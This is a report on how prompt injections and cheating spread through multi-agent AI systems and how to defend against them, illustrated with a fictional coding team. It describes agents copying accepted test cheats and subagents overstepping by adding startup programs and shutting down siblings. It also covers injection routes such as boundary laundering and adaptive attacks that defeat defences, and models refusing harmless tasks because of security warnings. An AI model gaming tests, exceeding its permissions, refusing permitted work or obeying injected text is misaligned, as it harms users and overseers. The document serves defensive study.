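Extra exposures added less than the simple formula predicts. GPT-5.6-terra cheated 17% of the time when it could see no accepted cheats, 58% when it could see one and 68% when it could see three. The formula, which assumes that each exposure has an independent effect, predicts about 89% for three.

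Clearing an agent's context removed most of the effect. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

The network results come from one model, GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company can't assume that one supplier's models will always be safer.

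### Measuring the rate in your own system

A company can estimate R in an isolated copy of its system, using the same models, memory and permissions as the real one:

1. Choose a harmless test instruction, such as adding a code word to a file and asking other agents to do the same. Count an agent as infected only if it passes the instruction on. Harmless instructions may spread more easily than harmful ones, so also test one that asks for a forbidden action with a dummy target.
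2. Use the logs to count how many different agents read each agent's messages and files before someone resets or cleans it. Keep separate counts for each role, and include shared storage.
3. Plant the instruction in one agent and let the system run through several sessions, with the usual context resets. Record which agent infected which.
4. Calculate the chance of infection separately for each hop and role. Leave out the planted agent, because it may spread the instruction better than agents that caught it.
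5. Combine the contacts and chances into one R, using the matrix if roles or models differ. Repeat the test after changing a model, a prompt or a memory system.

A small test can't show that R is below 1. Wu and colleagues point out that if none of 20 independent trials succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. With 8 contacts per agent, R could then be as high as 1.1. To conclude that R is below 1, a tester needs roughly three times as many infection-free trials as an agent has contacts, or 23 trials for 8 contacts and 89 for 30. The conclusion applies only to the instructions tested, so the tester should also let an attacking model rewrite them after each failed attempt.

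R is less useful for a very small group. Larkfield has only four coding agents, so an infection would soon run out of agents to infect, and even a single hop could do serious damage. The company should instead count how often a test instruction in a customer's bug ticket reaches the reviewer, which can release code. It would need to estimate R if it connected its agents to a chat with hundreds of agents from other companies.

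## Limiting the spread between agents

A company can make agents less likely to adopt an injected instruction, cut off infected agents before they reach many others, or restrict what an infected agent can do. Restrictions matter most for a small team like Larkfield's, where an instruction that spreads from one agent to just one other can do serious damage.

### Making agents harder to persuade

A warning in each agent's prompt is easy to add, but it can make agents stop helping each other. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how such defences affect both security and cooperation in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Soon after the agents began an ordinary research task, the researchers sent one of them an instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They never sent it directly to the manager or to the engineer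 in charge of the robot, so it would normally have to pass through other agents to reach the engineer.

The team tested four defences. Two were instructions in the system prompt. The passive instruction told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to work against the spread. The other two, which the team called vaccines, were false memories of handling a malicious request safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also warned its colleagues. The memories concerned unrelated incidents, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an address.

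To measure cooperation, the team took 30 agents in the middle of their work, gave them harmless but unusual requests, and counted how many they carried out. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
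| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "tax" in the title is this lost cooperation. Instructions made agents refuse 26 to 35 more of every 100 harmless requests, while vaccines caused no measurable loss of cooperation. This may be because an example shows the model what a malicious request looks like, whereas a general warning doesn't specify how suspicious to be. The differences in security between the four defences are small for figures based on 180 runs each, so their ranking is uncertain.

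Individual models varied much more. With either instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but the share of unusual requests it carried out fell from 92% to 26% with one instruction and 17% with the other. GPT-3.5 became less secure with both instructions. The models are old, the attacks came from 12 fixed prompts, and obeying odd requests is only a rough measure of teamwork. Teams that test a warning should count how many harmless requests the models refuse.

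More recent tests of warnings also gave mixed results. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), prompting single agents to ignore instructions in tool results reduced attack success by different amounts across four models, and sometimes not at all. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a warning against mind viruses that worked far better, perhaps because it described one recognisable pattern, a request to do something and pass the request on. Ordinary tasks seldom contain such requests, so a narrow warning may also reduce cooperation less.

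*AgentAntibody* (2026) extends the vaccine idea with a memory that learns from the attacks an agent encounters. Attacks succeeded less often as the agent was used. The memory also gives attackers another store to try to poison.

Developers can also train the model to tell its user's instructions apart from text with less authority. A company gets this protection just by choosing a model that does this better, but it can't adjust the training or see where the protection will fail.

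### Finding and isolating infected agents

If some agents adopt the instruction anyway, software can look for them in the pattern of messages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treat the team as a graph, with a node for each agent and a link for each channel between two agents. After every round of conversation, the system does the following:

1. It turns what each agent has written so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It does the same for the messages on each link.
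2. A graph neural network combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that send it messages. After two such steps, an agent's numbers also reflect agents two links away.
3. From the result, the network estimates the probability that each agent is under attack.
4. The system removes all outgoing links of the agents it flags. They can still read messages but can't send any.

The researchers trained the detector on simulated conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 agents were connected in a star-shaped layout and attackers argued for wrong answers. After three rounds, 74% of agents gave wrong answers without the defence and 29% with it. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on a group of 65, where it cut that share from 51% to 12%.

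With Claude 3.5 Haiku, G-Safeguard made attacks through malicious tools more successful in all four layouts. In the star layout, for example, the success rate rose from 17% to 25%. This may be because the detector silenced healthy agents whose messages would have helped the others.

G-Safeguard acts only after a round has finished, so it can't prevent the first infection. It also looks for the original attackers, but the agents they have infected may keep spreading the instruction. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that by the third round, attack success was 11% higher in a memory attack and 30% higher in a tool attack when they dealt only with attackers than when they also dealt with infected agents.

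The INFA-Guard system therefore estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It bases these estimates on the agent's latest reply, the change since the previous reply, and the average of all replies so far. An infected agent started out healthy, so its replies should show a change that an attacker's don't.

The system also uses the fact that an infection must come from somewhere. During training, it adds this penalty for each agent:

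P × (1 − a)² × (1 − b)²

P is the estimated probability that an agent is infected, and a and b are the highest attacker and infection probabilities among its neighbours. When P is 0.9, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the penalty is 0.47 because no neighbour is a likely source of the supposed infection. If a is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to 0.006. In use, when the detector reports an isolated infection, the software either clears that agent or changes its verdict on a neighbour.

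INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it considers least likely to be one. Infected agents stay in the team, but a language model removes malicious content from their replies, and they can recover as healthy messages come to outnumber harmful ones. The table shows the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds in a random layout:

| Model and attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
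|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, arguments for wrong answers | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, malicious tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, arguments for wrong answers | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, malicious tools | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, poisoned memory | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

Treating infected agents separately clearly helped in these tests, although the two systems tied on maths problems. None of the attackers tried to evade the detector, and both systems need labelled examples of attacks to learn from.

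The replacement step also suits only some teams. A copy has the role, tools and memory of the agent it was made from, which is fine when several similar agents debate a question. At Larkfield, it could replace the reviewer with a third programmer. A team of specialists is better off isolating the suspect agent and waiting for a person to step in.

### What a new subagent should inherit

Permissions limit the damage from undetected infections. Software outside the model has to enforce them, so that no text an agent reads can give it more permissions. Enforcement becomes harder when agents create other agents while they work.

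In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) studied such subagents on OpenClaw, the platform that AgentWorm attacked. They told a main agent to read out a file whenever it saw the word "popcorn", then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When someone said "popcorn" to the subagent, it read out the file, because it had received a full copy of its parent's context, including this unrelated rule. If every new agent gets such a copy, one injection into the main agent reaches all its descendants, and the attacker doesn't have to get each of them to store it.

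If an operator finds the injection and removes it from the parent, subagents that are already running still have copies that contain it. Subagents also had too much power. One made a disguised program start at every login, and another shut down a sibling that was tracking the price of bitcoin. The same weaknesses appeared with models from five other suppliers, so changing the model would not have fixed them.

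Cai and colleagues propose these rules:

- A subagent gets only the tools its role needs. Nobody can add to them later, and a parent can't grant a permission it lacks.
- An agent can stop its own subagents but not its siblings.
- The platform labels each part of the parent's memory, and a subagent receives only the parts its role is cleared to see.
- When the parent withdraws a piece of information, the platform records this in a shared log that subagents check before acting on it.

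The researchers explain how each rule would block the corresponding attack, but they give no measurements. The memory rule depends on correct labels, which an infected parent might get wrong. The log works best if the platform does the checking, because a model may skip it. Two other platforms, Hermes and Agent Zero, already start subagents from a short prompt for their role, which makes it harder for an attack to spread even without these rules.

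### What a signature proves

Agents also need to know who sent each message. A digital signature is a value that a sender calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since. This stops an attacker from passing off an injection as a message from the manager.

Signing messages doesn't stop an infected manager, because a signature verifies only who sent a task. If Larkfield's planner copies a fraudster's paragraph into a task and signs the task, the signature is valid even though the paragraph may be unsafe to follow.

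In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attach a provenance record to each signed message. The record lists the agent that originated the message, the task that produced it, and all earlier contributors. Software can then apply a rule such as "no release without a person's approval if a customer's ticket appears in the history". The platform should write the record, since an infected agent could leave out a source.

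Signatures are more useful between companies, where no single platform operator can see every sender. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a system for this setting, BlockA2A, which gives agents verifiable identities, keeps an audit log and lets operators revoke an agent's access.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A stricter design prevents outside text from choosing an agent's actions at all. CaMeL, which its developers built for single agents, works like this:

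1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. As the program runs, it stores the tools' results in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. If the program needs to have some text understood, for example to summarise it, it sends the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. An interpreter tracks where each value came from. It can also block calls that break a policy, such as one against emailing private data to outsiders.

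An injection in a document can make the summary wrong, but it can't add a tool call to the program.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together, even when every agent follows CaMeL's rules. They asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applications over Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an injected instruction, and the orchestrator put the summary into its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

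The researchers call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it crosses to the next. They prove that it can happen for some request in any such team with at least two agents and one untrusted source, provided that agents can pass on what they read.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the data. In the Slack example, the notification agent would see only "send the enclosed text to the enclosed recipient".

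The table shows how often injections succeeded in 949 attempts per model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks in the same benchmark, so it may often have failed at the attacker's task too. Its low rate is therefore probably not a sign of strong defences.

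Even with multi-CaMeL, outside data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program refunds the customer when a report confirms a fault, a false report still triggers a refund. The design also requires a plan before the agent has read anything, which is awkward for a programmer agent whose next step depends on an error message.

Zha and Wang propose a more flexible rule. An agent may read outside text, but the platform then treats its session as contaminated and blocks high-risk actions, such as sending messages, running programs and writing to memory. Anything the session still manages to write carries a taint label, and the platform won't load a labelled file into a session that can still take those actions. Only a process outside the model can remove the label. A person has to approve changes to instruction files, and free-form summaries can't enter trusted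 memory.

On one platform, this rule blocked every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued, but they give no figures. The rule would hamper an agent like Larkfield's planner, whose whole job is to read outside text and then send messages about it.

### Four measures on a team of six agents

Few studies measure several of these defences on the same team. Paul and Nandy did so in September 2026 with six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack with 50 injections each and four measures:

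- signed messages with a provenance record;
- a filter at every agent's boundary, which checks the format and length of messages and looks for instructions hidden in data;
- permissions limited to each agent's role;
- a monitor that flags unusual message patterns.

The table shows the success rates by the route the injection took. The last column is calculated from the others, weighted by the number of attack types on each route:

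| Measures | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Plus signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Plus filter | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Plus permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Plus monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| Plus all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

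Paul and Nandy give the final figure as 4.2%, which doesn't match their results for the four routes. Either way, the drop is large, and the measures clearly complement each other. The filter was most effective against attacks through tool results, signing against attacks through messages, and the monitor against manipulation of the orchestrator. Permissions lowered the overall rate least, but in these tests they stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, which would cause the worst damage.

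Signing has a surprisingly large effect, given that in one of the attacks on messages, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, which it can sign. The provenance checks may have caught these messages, or the test injections may have arrived without valid signatures. A company shouldn't expect the same result from signatures alone.

The study tested one small team of agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all from 2024. The researchers had refined the injections to get past prompt warnings but hadn't refined them against the four measures, so an attacker who knows the measures would probably do better. The measures added only about 5% to the running time, and the filter wrongly flagged only 2.3% of messages. The study didn't measure how many tasks the protected team still completed.

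### Hardened models or restricted systems

Some developers expect better-trained models to solve most of this problem. Others, including Paul and Nandy, want defences that no text can argue with.

GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that training can defend against injections. It resisted all 949 in the multi-agent benchmark with no special architecture, while GPT-4.1 followed more than a third. A model trained this way can also still change its plans as it learns more. But training can also make a model refuse harmless tasks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the benchmark's 97, possibly because they resembled a security test.

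The 949 injections were also fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as general immunity. Adaptive attacks still work against recent models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an attacking model found working injections against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 queries to the target and despite Google's additional filters. An older, ready-made attack worked in 2 scenarios.

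Added defences that rely on a model's judgement have the same weakness. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested one on a team of medical agents. An attacker that rewrote its text up to five times still succeeded in 27–31% of cases, down from 64–77% without the defence.

The best evidence for system design is that no attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model tested, including models that are easy to fool. Its protection comes from limiting what the planning model can see, so a more persuasive injection doesn't help the attacker. The defence also makes the agents less useful. On a benchmark of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and adding the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the two losses totalled about 14 points.

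Filters let more attacks through than defences such as CaMeL, but they allow the agent to complete more of its tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on a GPT-4o mini agent succeeded 45% of the time without a defence, and the agent completed 70% of its tasks. With the PromptArmor filter, these figures were 12.5% and 75%. With CaMeL, they were 5% and 32.5%.

Strong models therefore lose less usefulness from a strict design, but they also seem to need it less. For GPT-5.5, the strict design reduced usefulness on the benchmark without improving security, because every attack had already failed without it. A strict design could still stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. That protection is worth losing 14 points of usefulness where one successful attack would be a disaster, such as when releasing code or moving money, but probably not where a person will check the result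 before it takes effect.

### Layers for Larkfield's coding team

Larkfield's main concern is the path from a customer's bug ticket to the release of code. The company should start with what each agent can read and do:

| Part of the team | Reads | Can change | Can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Ticket fields with fixed choices, such as product and error code | The task list | See customers' own words, edit code |
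| Programmers | The task, the customer's description, the code | Their own copy of the code | Use the internet, edit instruction files or build scripts |
| Reviewer | The proposed change and its test results | Its verdict | Edit code, release it |
| Release program (not a model) | Verdict, test results, provenance record | The live software | Release a change that came from a ticket without a person's approval |

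This design borrows multi-CaMeL's two channels without its fixed plans. The planner decides who does what but never sees the customer's description. A programmer needs the description to reproduce the fault, so an injection can still infect the programmer and reach the reviewer through a comment in the code. An infected reviewer can do no more than give a wrong verdict. The drawback is that a person has to look at every fix that began with a customer's report. If that takes too long, Larkfield could skip this check for changes that affect only the wording of a page.

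Any subagent that a programmer creates should start with only its task description and no tools that the programmer lacks, and it should shut down when the task is done. Larkfield can also give agents a narrow warning against adding startup steps or passing on requests to add them. It should run last month's tickets with and without the warning to see how many more ordinary tasks the agents refuse because of it.

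The company can leave out graph-based detection, since a detector would have little to compare among only four specialists. Simple alerts, for example on any attempt to edit an instruction file, would be more useful. The company can wait to add signatures until agents from other companies join, because Larkfield's own platform already identifies which agent sent each message.

### Cleaning up and restarting

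A restart alone doesn't remove an instruction like AgentWorm's from an agent's files, and an agent that someone has cleaned can catch the infection again from a colleague. There seems to be little published evidence on recovery, so these steps follow from how the infections persist:

1. Stop all four agents at the same time, along with their subagents and scheduled sessions. Block releases, and cancel the passwords and access keys the agents could use.
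2. Copy the logs, memories and files before deleting anything, so that investigators can trace the infection.
3. Find the earliest suspicious entry. Restore the instruction files, skills and memories from versions that a person approved before that time, and empty the scratch directory and the package cache.
4. Don't ask an infected agent to clean or summarise its own memory, because the summary may carry the instruction along. If some later memories are worth keeping, a person should pick them out.
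5. Have a person check every code change since the first suspicious entry, including those the reviewer approved, and undo the ones nobody can explain.
6. Take the original ticket out of the queue, and search for others like it. Otherwise the planner will pass the same ticket to a clean programmer on its first morning back.
7. Replay the ticket in an isolated copy of the restored team. If the instruction reaches a second agent, close that path before going further.
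8. Issue new access keys and bring the agents back one at a time, with releases still blocked. Compare their instruction files with the approved versions after each of the first few sessions, and allow releases again only when all four have worked together without a change that nobody requested.

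## Testing the assembled system

Larkfield's planner, programmers, reviewer and release program could each pass their own tests, and the team could still release a fraudster's code. Separate checks often miss the same attacks, and components can behave differently once connected.

### Why checks fail together

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each check's misses are attacks that all three miss, about 5% get through, 50 times as many.

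Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same actions in software that approves or blocks an agent's actions before they run. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the software should have blocked. Both judges missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, about what independence would predict. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

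A weaker check of a different kind can therefore add more than a second strong one, if it covers the right subject. The rules weren't written for cloud systems, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about them. Adding cloud rules cut the rules' overall miss rate by a fifth, but stopped none of the actions that had got past any group of three judges. Yang couldn't tell how much of the judges' overlap arose because some actions are hard for any judge; estimates ranged from 32% to 62%. These tests included no attacker who adapted to the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

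Components can also change what other components receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put several safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. They attacked six safeguards separately and calculated from the results that 47% of harmful requests would get past all six. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57% did. With a seventh safeguard, the stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, although the separate tests suggested it would refuse 60. It refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone, probably because two of the safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model generates its answer.

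### Safe models in an unsafe combination

Software engineers have long known that features that work separately can clash when combined, as *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recounts. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early demonstration with language models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They split harmful tasks into a difficult but harmless part for a strong model and an easy but harmful part for a weaker model with fewer safeguards. On one coding task, a pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The strong model received only harmless requests, so testing it separately would not have revealed the danger.

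Those models are now old, and the attacker combined them from outside. In a more recent study, the combination was part of the product. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which can delegate reading to cheaper models. The agents answered questions from a folder that contained a genuine record and at least one forgery. Each forgery had an impossible date and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The table shows how many of 180 answers the forgeries changed from right to wrong:

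| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads and reports | Weaker model works alone | Copy of the strong model reads and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 20 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries | 1 | 75 | 136 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 44 | 58 | 1 |

The strong models were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and the weaker ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra. Delegation alone did no harm. The last column is almost all zeros, and reading a folder without forgeries caused no errors. The harm came from delegating the reading to a model that was easier to fool.

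With several forgeries, Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. Haiku reported the problem in only 96 runs when it read the files for Opus. Opus still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96, so lost information explains only part of the failure. A forged correction notice also fooled GPT-5.6-sol, another strong model, in 172 of 180 runs without any delegation.

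In a smaller test, two simple changes each reduced the number of wrong answers. Requiring a quotation from the original record cut it from 15 in 40 to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable cut it to 1. The difference between the two results could be due to chance.

### Defences that conflict

A defence against one risk can make another worse. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) ran 166 tests on 32 models with such a defence, checking for other risks such as bias and leaks of private data. In 77.1% of the tests, the other risk changed by a statistically significant amount, usually for the worse, and some risks more than doubled. Direct questions could miss a privacy problem that a determined attempt to extract data revealed. In five selected cases, the team reduced the side effect by freezing the parts of the network that affected both risks during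 defence training.

Larkfield's group faces a similar trade-off if it hardens the fraud model. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) warns that adversarial training may make it easier to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. One defence can also disable another, as secure aggregation disables MultiKrum.

The Aalto researchers predict such conflicts by looking at when each defence acts and whether a later defence interferes with something an earlier one relies on. Their method was right about 27 of 30 previously untested combinations. It could help Larkfield decide which combinations to try, but the company would still have to test them because the predictions can be wrong.

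### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Stacked defences can look very good against known attacks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 jailbreak defences, alone and in many combinations. The best single guard cut attack success by 79.9% on average. Their recommended combination for high-security systems, with six defences at three stages, cut it by 97.4% but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 9%. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini, this combination stopped every attack but refused 7.6% of a set of harmless requests that the unprotected model had answered.

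The researchers chose attacks that had worked against undefended models, and didn't redesign them to defeat the combination. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much this can matter in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences with methods that repeatedly propose attacks, score the results and revise the most promising ones. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

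People were even better attackers than automated search. More than 500 took part in a competition with 40 challenges and broke every one. On a subset that both attempted, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues tested the 12 defences separately, so their results don't show how well Luo and Han's combination would work. But they warn that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem, which is a good reason to test the combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a whole stack of seven safeguards adaptively, and only 2% of harmful requests got through. Nearly all of that protection came from one guard model. Alone, the guard let through 3% under the same attack but 19% under a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget. A low success rate for one kind of attack therefore doesn't show that a defence will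 stop others, so testers need to try several kinds.

### A test procedure

Larkfield can test its coding team in an isolated copy as follows:

1. Set the attacker's goal for the whole system, such as getting code released that no employee requested. Check the released software to see whether the attack worked. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attackers sometimes learned to earn high scores without achieving the real goal, so a person should also check the successes.
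2. Record how often attacks succeed with the defences off. An attack that fails even then reveals nothing about them. Then cut the connection under study and repeat the attack. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, recommends this comparison because a failure in a group of agents may have nothing to do with their interaction.
3. Let the attacker adapt. Tell the testers how the defences work, show them the results of each attempt, and use both people and automated search.
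4. Start the compromise in different places. The same review distinguishes attackers who control outside content, a user's account, a member of the system, or shared infrastructure. At Larkfield, these could be a customer's ticket, an employee's login, one of the programmers, and the package cache.
5. Measure useful work in the same runs, including how many ordinary tickets the team completes and how many it passes to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral to a person counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. A referral should count only if someone will actually review it.
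6. Remove one defence at a time and let the attacker adapt again. Then remove pairs of defences that might cover for each other.
7. Repeat the test after replacing any model. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95, although the tests also delivered the requests differently.

A model can be replaced without the customer's knowledge. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, an older version answered 50 of 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only sign of the replacement was the version recorded with each answer. Larkfield should therefore log that version on every call.

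Suppose Larkfield runs 20 attack campaigns against each set-up, with these invented results:

| Set-up | Campaigns that got code released | Ordinary tickets completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 16 | 94% |
| All defences | 1 | 81% |
| Without the warning in the prompts | 1 | 88% |
| Without a person's approval | 2 | 86% |
| Without hiding customers' words from the planner | 2 | 83% |
| Without either of the last two | 13 | 89% |

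Removing either the approval step or the restriction on the planner alone makes almost no difference, but removing both lets most attacks through. A company that tested by removing one defence at a time might therefore conclude that it needed neither. The warning reduces useful work by seven points with no visible benefit. Larkfield could consider dropping it, but 20 campaigns are too few to show that it does nothing.

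For a pool like the five invoice readers, the tester should also measure systemic adversarial robustness.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose all 100 test attacks fail. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. The test therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate of three in 100. At that rate, a fraudster who sent 50 tickets would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Larkfield would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

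Real attempts are rarely independent. If the 100 attacks were ten ideas, each worded ten ways, and every wording of an idea failed for the same reason, the test contained only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is 26%.

An adaptive attacker learns from failure, so the thousandth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. In one of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model did badly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly turned them into a reliable attack. Stopping the test during the early failures would have made the system look more secure than it was.

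Counting whole campaigns is better. Each campaign should start afresh, with its own testers or random seed and a fixed budget, and count as one result however many attempts it includes. If ten such campaigns all fail, the upper limit is again 26%, but it now applies to the chance that a similar attacker with the same budget eventually succeeds. It does not apply to a more skilled attacker or one with a larger budget.

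Repeating a test matters even when nothing has changed, because the result can differ between runs. When Wang and Mannby ran the same test on the same fact twice, the two results disagreed 13% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed drew a clear conclusion from two runs on one model, and a third run overturned it.

### Questions for anyone who claims the system is secure

- What would an attacker have to achieve for you to count the whole system as broken?
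- How often did the same attacks succeed with the defences off?
- Did the attackers know how the defences worked, and could they revise their attacks after each failure?
- How many separate campaigns did you run, with what budget, and what success rate can you still not rule out?
- Which component did you assume the attacker controlled at the start, and what happened when you chose another?
- How many attacks got past all the checks together, and what did you find when you removed each check?
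- How much ordinary work did the system complete in the same tests, and how much did it refuse or pass to a person?
- Which other risks did you measure again after adding the defences?
- Which exact model versions did you test, and are they the ones answering today?
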